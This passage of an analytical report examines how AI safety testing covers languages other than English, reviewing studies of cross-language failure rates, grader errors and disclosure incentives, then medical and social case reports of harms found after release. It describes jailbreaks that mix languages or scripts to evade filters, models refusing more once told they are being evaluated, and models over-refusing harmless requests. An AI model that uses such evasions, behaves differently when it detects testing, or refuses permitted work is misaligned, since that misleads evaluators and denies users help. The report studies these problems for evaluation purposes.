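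Reporting on some subjects has declined. The average for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias also weakened. Meta published detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague statements for the latest one in the study. Reporting on differences between groups showed no clear trend, with quarterly averages between 0.25 and 1 from 2023 onwards.

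### Why developers test and publish

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that their organisation played it down in the current political climate. Another said that corporate customers worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation, but see less of that risk in unequal performance.

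Other interviewees described practical obstacles. Sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most social harms, at least within one culture. Designing a new kind of test takes a lot of time, and one non-profit developer lacked the research staff. There are also fewer evaluation resources for some regions. In the terms of the economic models, customers, regulators and bad publicity raise a developer's loss from failure, while a lack of tests and staff raises the cost of looking for failures. According to the interviews, developers may also neglect a harm simply because nobody has agreed how to measure it.

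Ten interviews are too few to show how common each of these reasons is. Response rates were also much lower outside Europe and North America, so the developers most likely to build for smaller languages are probably underrepresented.

The interviews give some direct evidence of selective disclosure. One interviewee said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. Several developers had published such figures before, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the decline. Nobody in the study described hiding a bad result in a particular language, but companies would have the same motive to do so.

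Developers can also gain by overstating their test coverage. "Tested in seven languages" is true whether the developer used a thousand Hindi prompts or ten, and it can reassure a buyer in Delhi in either case. Statements that make a product look worse deserve more trust. Anthropic says that Claude's output quality varies by language and publishes several scores on which Fable 5.1 did worse than older models. These disclosures make it unlikely that the results were invented, though the tests may still be incomplete.

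Third parties could check these claims, but they concentrate on popular models. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties evaluated American models most, followed by Chinese ones, and models from elsewhere much less. The researchers favoured well-known models when choosing their sample, which may exaggerate the difference. A small developer in Nairobi may have neither the staff to test its own model nor a university group that wants to test it.

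### Weapons and cyber tests

Developers jointly describe their English-centred testing in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of well-resourced ones. Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risks and advanced cyber risks is especially concentrated in English.

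Part of the reason is that these tests have to measure uplift, which is how much further someone gets with the model than without it. The Fable 5.2 tests included a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In results quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. To repeat the exercise in Korean, a developer would need Korean-speaking participants and graders, and an estimate of what people can find by searching the web in Korean. If they can find less than they would in English, the same answer from the model gives more uplift.

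The Frontier Model Forum says each test needs both expert knowledge of the danger and native fluency. Each added requirement shrinks the pool of testers. If a language had 300 suitable virologists (an invented number), one in ten was willing to do the work and one in five of those could get permission to see the material, six would remain. US export-control law and similar rules elsewhere can restrict who may read the prompts, and the expert a developer needs is often foreign. The need for secrecy makes testing harder still, because a translator, a translation service or a labelling platform could leak instructions for an attack.

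All this makes a weapons test in a new language far more expensive than the jailbreak prompts that researchers have bought for 50 cents each. But the Forum gives no prices and no count of the available experts. Its members would also benefit if regulators came to see wide testing as impractical. The admission that safety training is mostly in English is easier to believe because it reflects badly on them.

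As no developer can test every language in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers:

- Full capability coverage for high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- Basic capability coverage for additional languages.
- A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

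Jailbreak tests would cover more languages, since attackers can choose any language. The Forum doesn't assign languages to tiers or define the minimum, so a company could translate a few dozen prompts into Hausa and claim to have met it. Using available resources as a criterion also favours languages that already have tests, as in Masakhane's grading of African languages.

The criteria may help explain why Anthropic chose its seven languages for testing everyday harms. The seven use six scripts, and Spanish and Portuguese would not add another. Testing a variety of scripts helps find filters that fail on unfamiliar letters, but it is less useful to the many people who write to chatbots in Portuguese.

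Testing a list of languages one at a time can also miss attacks that mix them. Someone can write half a request in Tagalog and half in English, or spell Hindi in Latin letters, to get past a filter that would catch the same request in one language and its usual script. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to test such combinations and to report results by language, dialect or script, and type of harm. It warns against a single overall score. Eight weeks later, Anthropic published its single rate for seven languages. The Forum's advice concerns weapons and cyber tests, but it applies equally to everyday harms.

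### What local builders test

Organisations that build services on other companies' models often know their users much better than the model's developer does. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers eight such services in farming, health, education and law. The services operated in India, Bangladesh, Colombia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Ghana, and supported 18 languages. The researchers interviewed 17 of the people who built or ran them. All eight services were free and non-profit, so commercial ones may do things differently. Two of the four researchers had helped to develop three of the services, although they didn't conduct or give interviews.

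Most teams checked language quality informally. FarmerChat, an advice service with about 15,000 users, was the exception. Its staff prepared accurate transcripts of farmers' voice messages and used them to test each new speech-recognition model. Besides counting wrong words, they gave extra weight to errors in numbers and in the names of crops, pests and diseases. An ordinary error count gives every wrong word the same weight, but if the model transcribes *masoor* (red lentil) as "mushroom", FarmerChat will answer the wrong question.

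Even careful teams can only test systems that exist, and some languages have few or none. FarmerChat works in two zones of Ethiopia, one where people speak Amharic and one where they speak Oromo, which most models don't support. For Kikuyu, the team found models that could write text but none that could recognise speech, and many of its users prefer speaking to typing.

The team behind ReadAI, a service that assesses children's reading in Hindi and Marathi, found that speech models designed for adults performed poorly with children. ReadAI's parent organisation collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children to build a new model. The first recordings came from children of the right age who spoke the right languages, but they were made with noise-cancelling microphones, so the model performed poorly in noisy real-life assessments and the team had to collect data again.

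Smaller teams had fewer options. VetBot, a veterinary service with fewer than 500 users, failed to recognise local Tamil words for "fever". Its developers added such words to the model's instructions until there were too many, then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. Experts also found that it confused the similar Tamil words for lambs and goats, and answered questions about lambs with treatments for goats. A general Tamil safety test would be unlikely to cover either problem.

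Human review was the main safeguard. Doctors checked every message from CataractBot, which advises eye-surgery patients. PROMPTS, a text-message service for about 350,000 women in Africa, sent medical questions to its human helpdesk and let the model answer the rest. Staff reviewed the model's answers in Hausa until they trusted it, but its Swahili answers could be sent without review because the model was more mature in that language. Existing classifiers kept failing to identify urgent messages because women mixed English with their own languages, so the team trained its own on roughly 100,000 hand-labelled messages.

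Expert review can protect users even when a service publishes no test scores, so a missing score doesn't prove that the service is unsafe. But this kind of review takes a lot of work to sustain. Shiksha Copilot, which drafts lesson plans, needs teachers to review about 4,800 plans in every Indian state where it operates (about 800 for each of six grades), and to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. A staff member told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that this work threatens the project's long-term future.

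The teams addressed accuracy and obvious dangers but lacked the time and money to consider caste, cultural and identity-based bias. Reviewing answers one by one is also a poor way to find such bias, because each answer can look acceptable by itself. Testers would have to send the same question under names that suggest different castes and compare the replies.

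## Controlled comparisons across languages and cultures

A controlled comparison gives one model the same requests in several languages and keeps everything else as similar as possible. It can show whether the model behaves worse for people whom few evaluators test, which counts of papers and system cards can't show. Researchers have found large gaps between languages, but models don't always behave best in English, and some of the lowest failure rates come from models that didn't understand the question.

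### How many prompts it takes to find a failure

If a model fails on a share p of the requests people make in some language, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all pass is

(1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 prompts show no failure | Chance that 75 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% | 29 |
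| 5% | 36% | 2% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% | 2,995 |

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 20 of them in Hausa, and the model fails on 10 per cent of requests in Hausa and 1 per cent in other languages. The test has a 12 per cent chance of finding no Hausa failures. Even if it finds the expected two, the overall failure rate would be only about 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An evaluator who looked at the Hausa results separately and saw two failures in 20 could say only that the true rate probably lies between 3 and 30 per cent.

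Finding no failures also doesn't show that the failure rate is close to zero. If 75 prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still be about 4 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 75 about one time in twenty. All these figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of what people ask, so they don't apply to a test made up of twenty rewordings of one question about fraud, which would reveal very little about medical advice.

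Chance also affects the model's answers, because most models choose their words partly at random. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer one time in ten, a single run misses it 90 per cent of the time, and ten runs all miss it about 35 per cent of the time. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran every prompt ten times and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages than in English. A single run is therefore less reliable in low-resource languages, which usually get the fewest prompts.

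### Averages and worst cases

Yong and colleagues rework an older test of models from 2022 and 2023 and show how much an average can hide. The test scored harmlessness from 0 to 100 in ten languages.

| Model | Average score | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

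Vicuna scored above 83 in six of the ten languages, so its average of 69 would not have shown a buyer how badly it did in Bengali. ChatGPT ranked first by average score, but PaLM-2 ranked first when the models were compared on their worst language.

Missing languages also distort the table, because a model can look safer when it has no scores in the hardest languages. Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, the languages of two of Vicuna's three lowest scores. On the eight languages with scores for both models, Vicuna averages 78.9 and does better than Llama-2.

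Worst-case scores tend to overstate failure, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. If a model fails on exactly 10 per cent of requests in each of ten languages, and evaluators use 20 prompts per language, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one language will show a failure rate of 20 per cent or more. An evaluator who wants to publish the worst language's score therefore needs a decent number of prompts in every language, or at least a second round of testing in the language that came last.

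### Whether safeguards carry over

In the joint test by government institutes, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts, Vij and colleagues found that results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result for both models. When an answer passed in English and failed in another language, or the reverse, it was usually because the answers themselves differed. Differences in human judgement explained under a fifth of these cases.

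The gap was widest for jailbreaking, where some languages had about 50 per cent acceptable answers. With 251 prompts, the margin of error on such a figure is about 6 points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. Results also depended on the model. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in a single category. In the Cantonese tests, about as many answers failed only in Cantonese as failed only in English, but the team didn't test jailbreaking.

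*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a clearer difference, using a test that runs on a laptop in about two hours. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, was given 75 harmful requests in each of six languages: English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3 per cent) in the other languages. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 tries if the true rates were equal.

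That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in five translations, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Tagalog had only five failures, and the true English failure rate could be 4 per cent. Software translated the requests and graded the answers, and no native speakers checked the grades. The experiment is good evidence that a model with a clean English score can still fail in other languages, but it does not reliably show how many failures to expect.

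*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. Native speakers translated the prompts from English, and GPT-4o classified the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time.

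This measure is very strict. A safe answer in Hindi and a refusal in Tamil count as a disagreement, even though neither does the harm being tested for. All twelve labels also have to match. If each translation independently had an 84 per cent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about one time in eight. Grading errors also lower the figure. If a grader mislabelled one answer in ten at random, it would find full agreement at most about 28 per cent of the time, even for a perfectly consistent model. On another measure in the same study, the ten models' consistency across languages ranged from 58 to 85 per cent.

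The models differed from one another far more than this. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50 per cent for the small model Qwen 1.5. Qwen's rate of safe answers varied least between languages because it was under 5 per cent overall, so low variation does not by itself show that a model is safe.

English can also be the least safe language. Zhang and colleagues put 315 requests in ten languages to 16 models, run at different randomness settings for a total of 61 configurations, and collected 1.9 million answers. Overall, English had the highest failure rate, and 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. All but two of the 22 were versions of Grok or DeepSeek, so the count partly reflects how many Grok settings the researchers included. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of requests in English and 12.3 per cent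 in Bengali, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. With a different set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. Nobody can therefore predict whether a new model will be safer in English or in another language without measuring it.

The efficiency case for concentrating tests on English assumes that models score similarly across languages and that repairs made in English also work in other languages. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, summarise an experiment in which researchers corrected facts in a model in English, then tested the corrections in other languages. The corrections often did not work in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. This evidence is indirect, because developers usually repair models by further training rather than by editing single facts.

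Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, cites a result from an earlier study that is closer to what developers do. Safety training cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in well-resourced languages but by only 20 per cent in low-resource ones. If this is typical, safety work is less than half as effective in low-resource languages as in well-resourced ones. In the hypothetical example of market B, a separate test stopped being worthwhile only when English testing removed 90 per cent of the risk.

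Test results seem to carry over between languages better than repairs do. Zhang and colleagues hid one language's results and predicted them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, they rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Good data in nine languages therefore give an evaluator a fair idea of which requests will produce unsafe answers in a tenth. But they can't reveal a failure that exists only in the tenth, which may go unnoticed until someone is harmed after release.

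### Incomprehension mistaken for safety

Gaikwad dropped 25 further requests, all about copyright, from the results because they turned out to measure ability rather than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its lack of copyright violations in Yoruba wasn't evidence of safety.

In simplified form, a model's rate of harmful answers depends on two things:

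share of harmful answers = share of requests it understands × share of those it goes along with

Suppose one model understands a tenth of the harmful requests in a language and complies with all of those, while another understands every request and refuses nine out of ten. Both give harmful answers to 10 per cent of requests, but only the second has a working safeguard. The first will give more harmful answers as its grasp of the language improves.

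Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured comprehension separately. They gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws much of its vocabulary from English. More than half the requests were new ones about Nigerian situations. Two native speakers per language graded a sample of 120 answers for each model and language.

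| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Refusals, Yoruba | Requests understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

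Four of the six models gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but of these four, only Gemini understood most of the Yoruba requests. Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8 per cent of the requests and refused almost none. In Pidgin, it understood 87 per cent, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 28 per cent, twice its English rate. We would expect this pattern if a model learns a language before its safeguards work in that language.

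The comprehension figures also have problems. The graders judged that GPT-4o mini understood only 50 per cent of requests in English, compared with 72 per cent in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47 per cent of the English requests, so the graders probably counted many bare refusals as failures to understand. This should affect the Yoruba figures less, because five of the six models refused almost nothing in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B also gave harmful answers to more Yoruba requests than it was judged to understand. Anyanwu and colleagues saw it repeat requests word for word, and a repeated insult can do harm even if the model didn't understand it.

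Studies that count only refusals can err in the opposite direction. Faruna found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala. Each language had 14 requests, so a single response changed the rate by about 7 points. The English requests were blunt, while the others were placed in a local cultural setting, so the wording changed along with the language. The program that identified refusals searched for English phrases and could easily miss a refusal written in Hausa.

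An answer that isn't a refusal isn't always harmful, either. In Anyanwu and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash also refused 55 per cent of Yoruba requests, but native speakers judged only 6 per cent of its answers harmful. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would have raised that figure to 45 per cent. Faruna's results probably overstate the danger for the same reason, although the two studies used different requests and different versions of Gemini.

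### Harmless requests that models refuse

To measure over-refusal, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri included 125 harmless questions in each language. Mistral 7B did worst, refusing 61.6 per cent of them in Punjabi. A Punjabi speaker would find the model of little use, but these refusals would raise its score in most safety tests.

A safety test can reward over-refusal by accident. Zhang and colleagues' test uses 315 requests that an earlier team had published as harmful, but native speakers noticed one that seemed harmless. It asked how to stop criminals from misusing a credit card, and a model that refuses to help with that gets credit for safety. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate all 315 requests, it judged 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. About a seventh of the test's score may therefore reward over-refusal.

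Models also refuse more often when they are told that they are being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. In one condition, they added a note, in the language of the request, saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent in the Indian languages, but by only about 1 point in English.

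Without the note, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests was about 4 percentage points lower in the Indian languages than in English, but with it, the rates were level. If a model recognises a test, the results could therefore hide a gap that its users still face and make the model look less helpful to them than it is. Garg and colleagues told the models they were being tested, though, so their results don't show how often a model would recognise a test in Tamil on its own.

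### Errors by automated graders

Most of these studies rely on automated graders, and a grader that is less accurate in one language can create or hide a gap in measured safety. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5 per cent of the time in both English and Telugu. If the grader misses 40 per cent of the unsafe Telugu answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured rate in Telugu is 3 per cent, and the model looks safer in Telugu than in English. If the grader also flags 5 per cent of the safe Telugu answers as unsafe, the measured rate is almost 8 per cent, and the model looks less safe in Telugu.

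In the joint test, the grader and the human reviewers disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu, followed by Mandarin at 10.6 per cent, Farsi at 8.9 per cent and French at 8.3 per cent. French has plenty of digital text, so a lack of data can't fully explain the disagreement. The Cantonese reviewers reported errors in which the grader accepted answers that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps, ignored regional context, or was too confident about whether something, such as an unfamiliar poem, was fictional.

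Garg and colleagues' study also found a problem with Telugu. Native speakers checked 320 of the grader's labels in each Indian language. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with the grader at 0.85 to 0.91 in four of the languages but at 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the grader may read Telugu reasonably well but have trouble with a few repeated requests. One reviewer could find such prompts in a day or two, so a small human check is worthwhile even for an evaluator who can't afford to have people grade everything.

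A grader can agree with human reviewers on most answers and still be too inaccurate to measure a rare failure. Zhang and colleagues' grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with human reviewers 93 to 97 per cent of the time on whether an answer was safe. But most of the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations failed on only 2 to 7 per cent of requests, so the grader's errors could be as numerous as the failures it was meant to count. The human reviewers also used Google Translate for six of the ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, where a reliable check matters most.

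### Stereotypes that translated tests leave out

Evaluators who translate an English test can compare languages closely, but they will find only the harms the English test covers. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) began with local experts instead. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, decided which kinds of bias mattered most in each country. India's list included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance.

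The specialists then looked for stereotypes in the answers of four models, including versions of Claude and Llama. They wrote as ordinary users would, once in English and once in a regional language. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that the specialists flagged. A single message was enough in 86.1 per cent of these cases. Flattering generalisations about a city or a province were especially easy to get, so a test for insults alone would miss many of them.

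Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted failures and English for 30.6 per cent. These shares don't measure how often a model fails in each language. If participants had sent 5,000 messages in regional languages and 2,200 in English (invented figures), the failure rate would have been about 18.5 per cent in both. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' command of each language affected the split. The exercise is much more useful for identifying what to test than for measuring the gap between languages.

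It also doesn't show whether models are improving. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a larger follow-up with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but it tested whether AI applications leak data, not whether they repeat stereotypes.

### What causes the gaps

Poor translation is an obvious suspect. To separate it from other causes, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that examiners use to tell a weak student from a hard question. In their model, the probability of a safe answer is

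σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the request in English is β, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. The last term, α, describes how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

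For example, if α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0, the model answers safely in English 95 per cent of the time. If δ is −0.5 and γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the model answers a typical request safely 88 per cent of the time, but a request with a τ of 1 only 73 per cent of the time. A developer who knew only the overall Swahili score would conclude that the model is slightly less safe in Swahili, and would miss the requests that need attention.

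Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but it mattered more in extreme cases. Among the 50 prompts with the largest unexplained gaps, six had severe mistranslations, three times as many as expected by chance. Better translation would remove some of the strangest results but would not close the gap. Translation errors are still worth fixing, since native speakers found problems in 11 per cent of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they checked.

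Cultural differences may explain some of the remainder. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts that still produced extreme gaps. In 12 of them, they found that the idea was foreign to the culture or that the request sounded less threatening there. Requests about physical crimes such as theft also had larger gaps than requests about abstract harms such as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues consider the cultural explanation plausible but unproven, and most of the variation in τ still has no known cause.

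In their results, models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too, which suggests that a single mechanism is responsible for most refusals. If so, evaluators with little money could test a new language on fewer subjects, with more prompts on each. The pattern was strong in one set of prompts but only just met the researchers' threshold in another. It also concerns only refusals, so it doesn't show whether a model that refuses well in Swahili gives correct medical advice in that language.

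### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Many of the models in these experiments are small, and developers have since released successors to nearly all of them. The newest ones that Zhang and colleagues tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, are fast and cheap but are not their developers' most capable models. Results for cheap models matter to services with small budgets, but they are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

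The best evidence of change comes from two studies that used the same prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues cite the earlier one, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in well-resourced ones. When Zhang and colleagues used that study's prompts on later models, English was the least safe language overall. GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but no GPT configuration failed on more than 6.6 per cent of requests across the ten languages. The gap has therefore probably shrunk for openly harmful requests. But developers have had years to train on these published prompts, so models may have improved less on requests that weren't in their training data.

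Gaikwad also sees progress, because 9.3 per cent is far below the 79 per cent another team reported for GPT-4 in 2023. But the two tests used different models and prompts, so the comparison can't measure a trend. Newer models also weren't always safer. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the least safe Claude configuration used Haiku 4.5 and the safest used the much older Claude 3 Haiku, which may have done well partly by refusing more.

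None of these experiments includes the current leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show whether those models still have a gap. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless answers while refusing fewer harmless requests than almost any other recent model. That makes a large gap in a heavily tested language less likely, but a score pooled across languages can't rule one out in a language with few prompts. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' test on one new model would take 31,500 answers, which any developer could easily collect, and would give separate results for Javanese, Swahili and Bengali.

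## Case reports of failures found after release

Controlled comparisons find only the failures that someone looks for. Others emerge after a product is on sale, when a doctor notices an odd result, a journalist collects complaints or a researcher goes back through old records. Such case reports can't show how common failures are, but they show what the original tests missed and how long the failure lasted. In several cases, the people at risk had taken part in the original tests. In others, someone warned of the problem years before anyone acted.

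### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, explain how it works. With each heartbeat, the amount of light that gets through rises and falls slightly. The device calculates

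R = (pulsing part ÷ steady part, in red light) ÷ (pulsing part ÷ steady part, in infrared light)

and looks up R in a stored table to find the oxygen level. Manufacturers build the table from healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers measure the oxygen in their blood directly. The table works for everyone only if a given R always means the same oxygen level. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs light and changes its path, so the same R may mean different things in different people. Al-Halawani and colleagues suspect that the volunteers were not balanced across skin colours.

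The first studies of pulse oximeters disagreed. In 1985, researchers reported that one device read accurately in 31 patients they described as "pigmented". In 1990, Jubran and Tobin compared readings with blood samples from 54 intensive care patients and found that the readings were too high by an average of 3.3 percentage points in Black patients and 2.2 in white patients. In 2005, Bickler and colleagues lowered the oxygen of 21 volunteers in a laboratory and found average errors of 3.56 points in those with dark skin and 0.37 in those with light skin. With an error of 3.56 points, a patient whose true level is 88 per cent gets a reading of about 92. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a hospital may send home a Black patient who has a reading of 92 but is dangerously short of oxygen.

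These studies were small, and little changed until the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors relied on oximeters to decide who needed a hospital bed. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues examined the records of about 10,000 patients who had both an oximeter reading and a blood test. Among patients with oximeter readings of 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test showed a level below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.6 per cent of white patients. Hospitals had been collecting both measurements for years, so someone could have made this comparison much earlier without recruiting volunteers.

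US regulators first warned the public about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, 31 years after Jubran and Tobin's study. They had asked manufacturers in 2013 to include some dark-skinned people in their tests. But the trade magazine Sleep Review reports that only a quarter of the summaries published for devices cleared from 2016 to 2024 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have run the tests and left them out of the summary. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA said it expected some oximeters already on sale to meet stricter criteria without significant changes to hardware or software. Buyers of those devices had lacked the evidence to show this.

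The evidence of inaccuracy is strong but less uniform than the headline figures suggest. Al-Halawani and colleagues count 22 of 28 studies as finding that oximeters read too high in people with darker skin, but their own table describes at least three of those 22 as finding no meaningful difference. Results also vary between brands. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the problem outside intensive care too, in the general wards of US veterans' hospitals.

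Researchers know less about how much harm the errors did. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covered 87,971 patients and found that those with low oxygen that the oximeter missed more often suffered organ damage and died. Very sick patients may be more likely to have both a misleading reading and a bad outcome. A later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence to conclude firmly whether Black patients fared worse because of the errors.

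Sleep clinics use oximeters to count how often a patient's breathing falters at night. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research in which this method detected roughly 20 per cent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. A Black patient could therefore get a milder diagnosis for the same illness.

### Medicines whose trials included the people at risk

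Chlorproguanil-dapsone, sold as Lapdap, was a cheap malaria pill that GlaxoSmithKline developed for Africa with the World Health Organization and British public money. Doctors had known for decades that one of its ingredients, dapsone, can destroy red blood cells in people with G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects those cells. About 400 million people have the deficiency, and it is most common in places with a history of malaria because it gives some protection against the disease.

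The developers tested the drug on the right population. The main trial, which Alloueche and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2004, enrolled 1,850 young children in five African countries. The researchers found that children with the deficiency were at greater risk on Lapdap than on the older drug. But they measured haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, on day 14 only in children whose day 7 results had caused concern.

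A trial like this can easily make such a risk look small. Suppose 1,500 children take a drug, 150 of them have the deficiency, and 15 of those become severely anaemic. That is 1 per cent of everyone treated, but 10 per cent of the children with the deficiency. The danger is greater outside a trial, because few rural clinics could test for the deficiency, many people take malaria pills for any fever, and nobody calls them back a week later for a blood test.

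British regulators approved Lapdap in 2003. The full size of the risk emerged when the developers ran larger trials of a successor that combined Lapdap with a third drug. Patients with the deficiency had large falls in haemoglobin much more often than other patients, and some needed blood transfusions. GlaxoSmithKline withdrew Lapdap in 2008 and abandoned the successor. The problem took about five years to find, and it was found only because the company was developing another product.

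Zolpidem, a sleeping pill better known as Ambien, went on sale in the United States in the early 1990s. Its trials included women, but they concentrated on how well people slept rather than whether they could drive safely the next morning. In January 2013, US regulators announced that eight hours after a 10-milligram dose, about 15 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair their driving, because women clear it more slowly. The regulators halved the recommended dose for women, about 20 years after approving the drug.

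By then, US regulators had received about 700 reports of impaired driving or road accidents among people who took zolpidem. The reports couldn't establish whether the drug was the cause, because they often left out the dose, when the driver took it, or whether the driver had also been drinking. The regulators acted after newer studies connected blood levels with driving performance. Some experts think they overreacted. European regulators reviewed zolpidem in 2014 and kept the same dose for both sexes, and in 2019 Greenblatt and colleagues argued that nobody had shown that women's higher blood levels put them at greater risk. This debate was possible only because results were available for each sex.

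A trial can therefore include a group and still miss harms to it. The Lapdap trial enrolled the right children but did too little follow-up of the ones at risk, and zolpidem's trials included women but focused on a different outcome.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In the years before 2017, Facebook became the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and users posted calls for violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 the security forces killed thousands of Rohingya and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes Amnesty International's conclusion that Facebook's algorithms had been "intensifying a storm of hatred" in the months and years before. Because the army planned and carried out the violence, nobody can say how much of it would have happened without Facebook.

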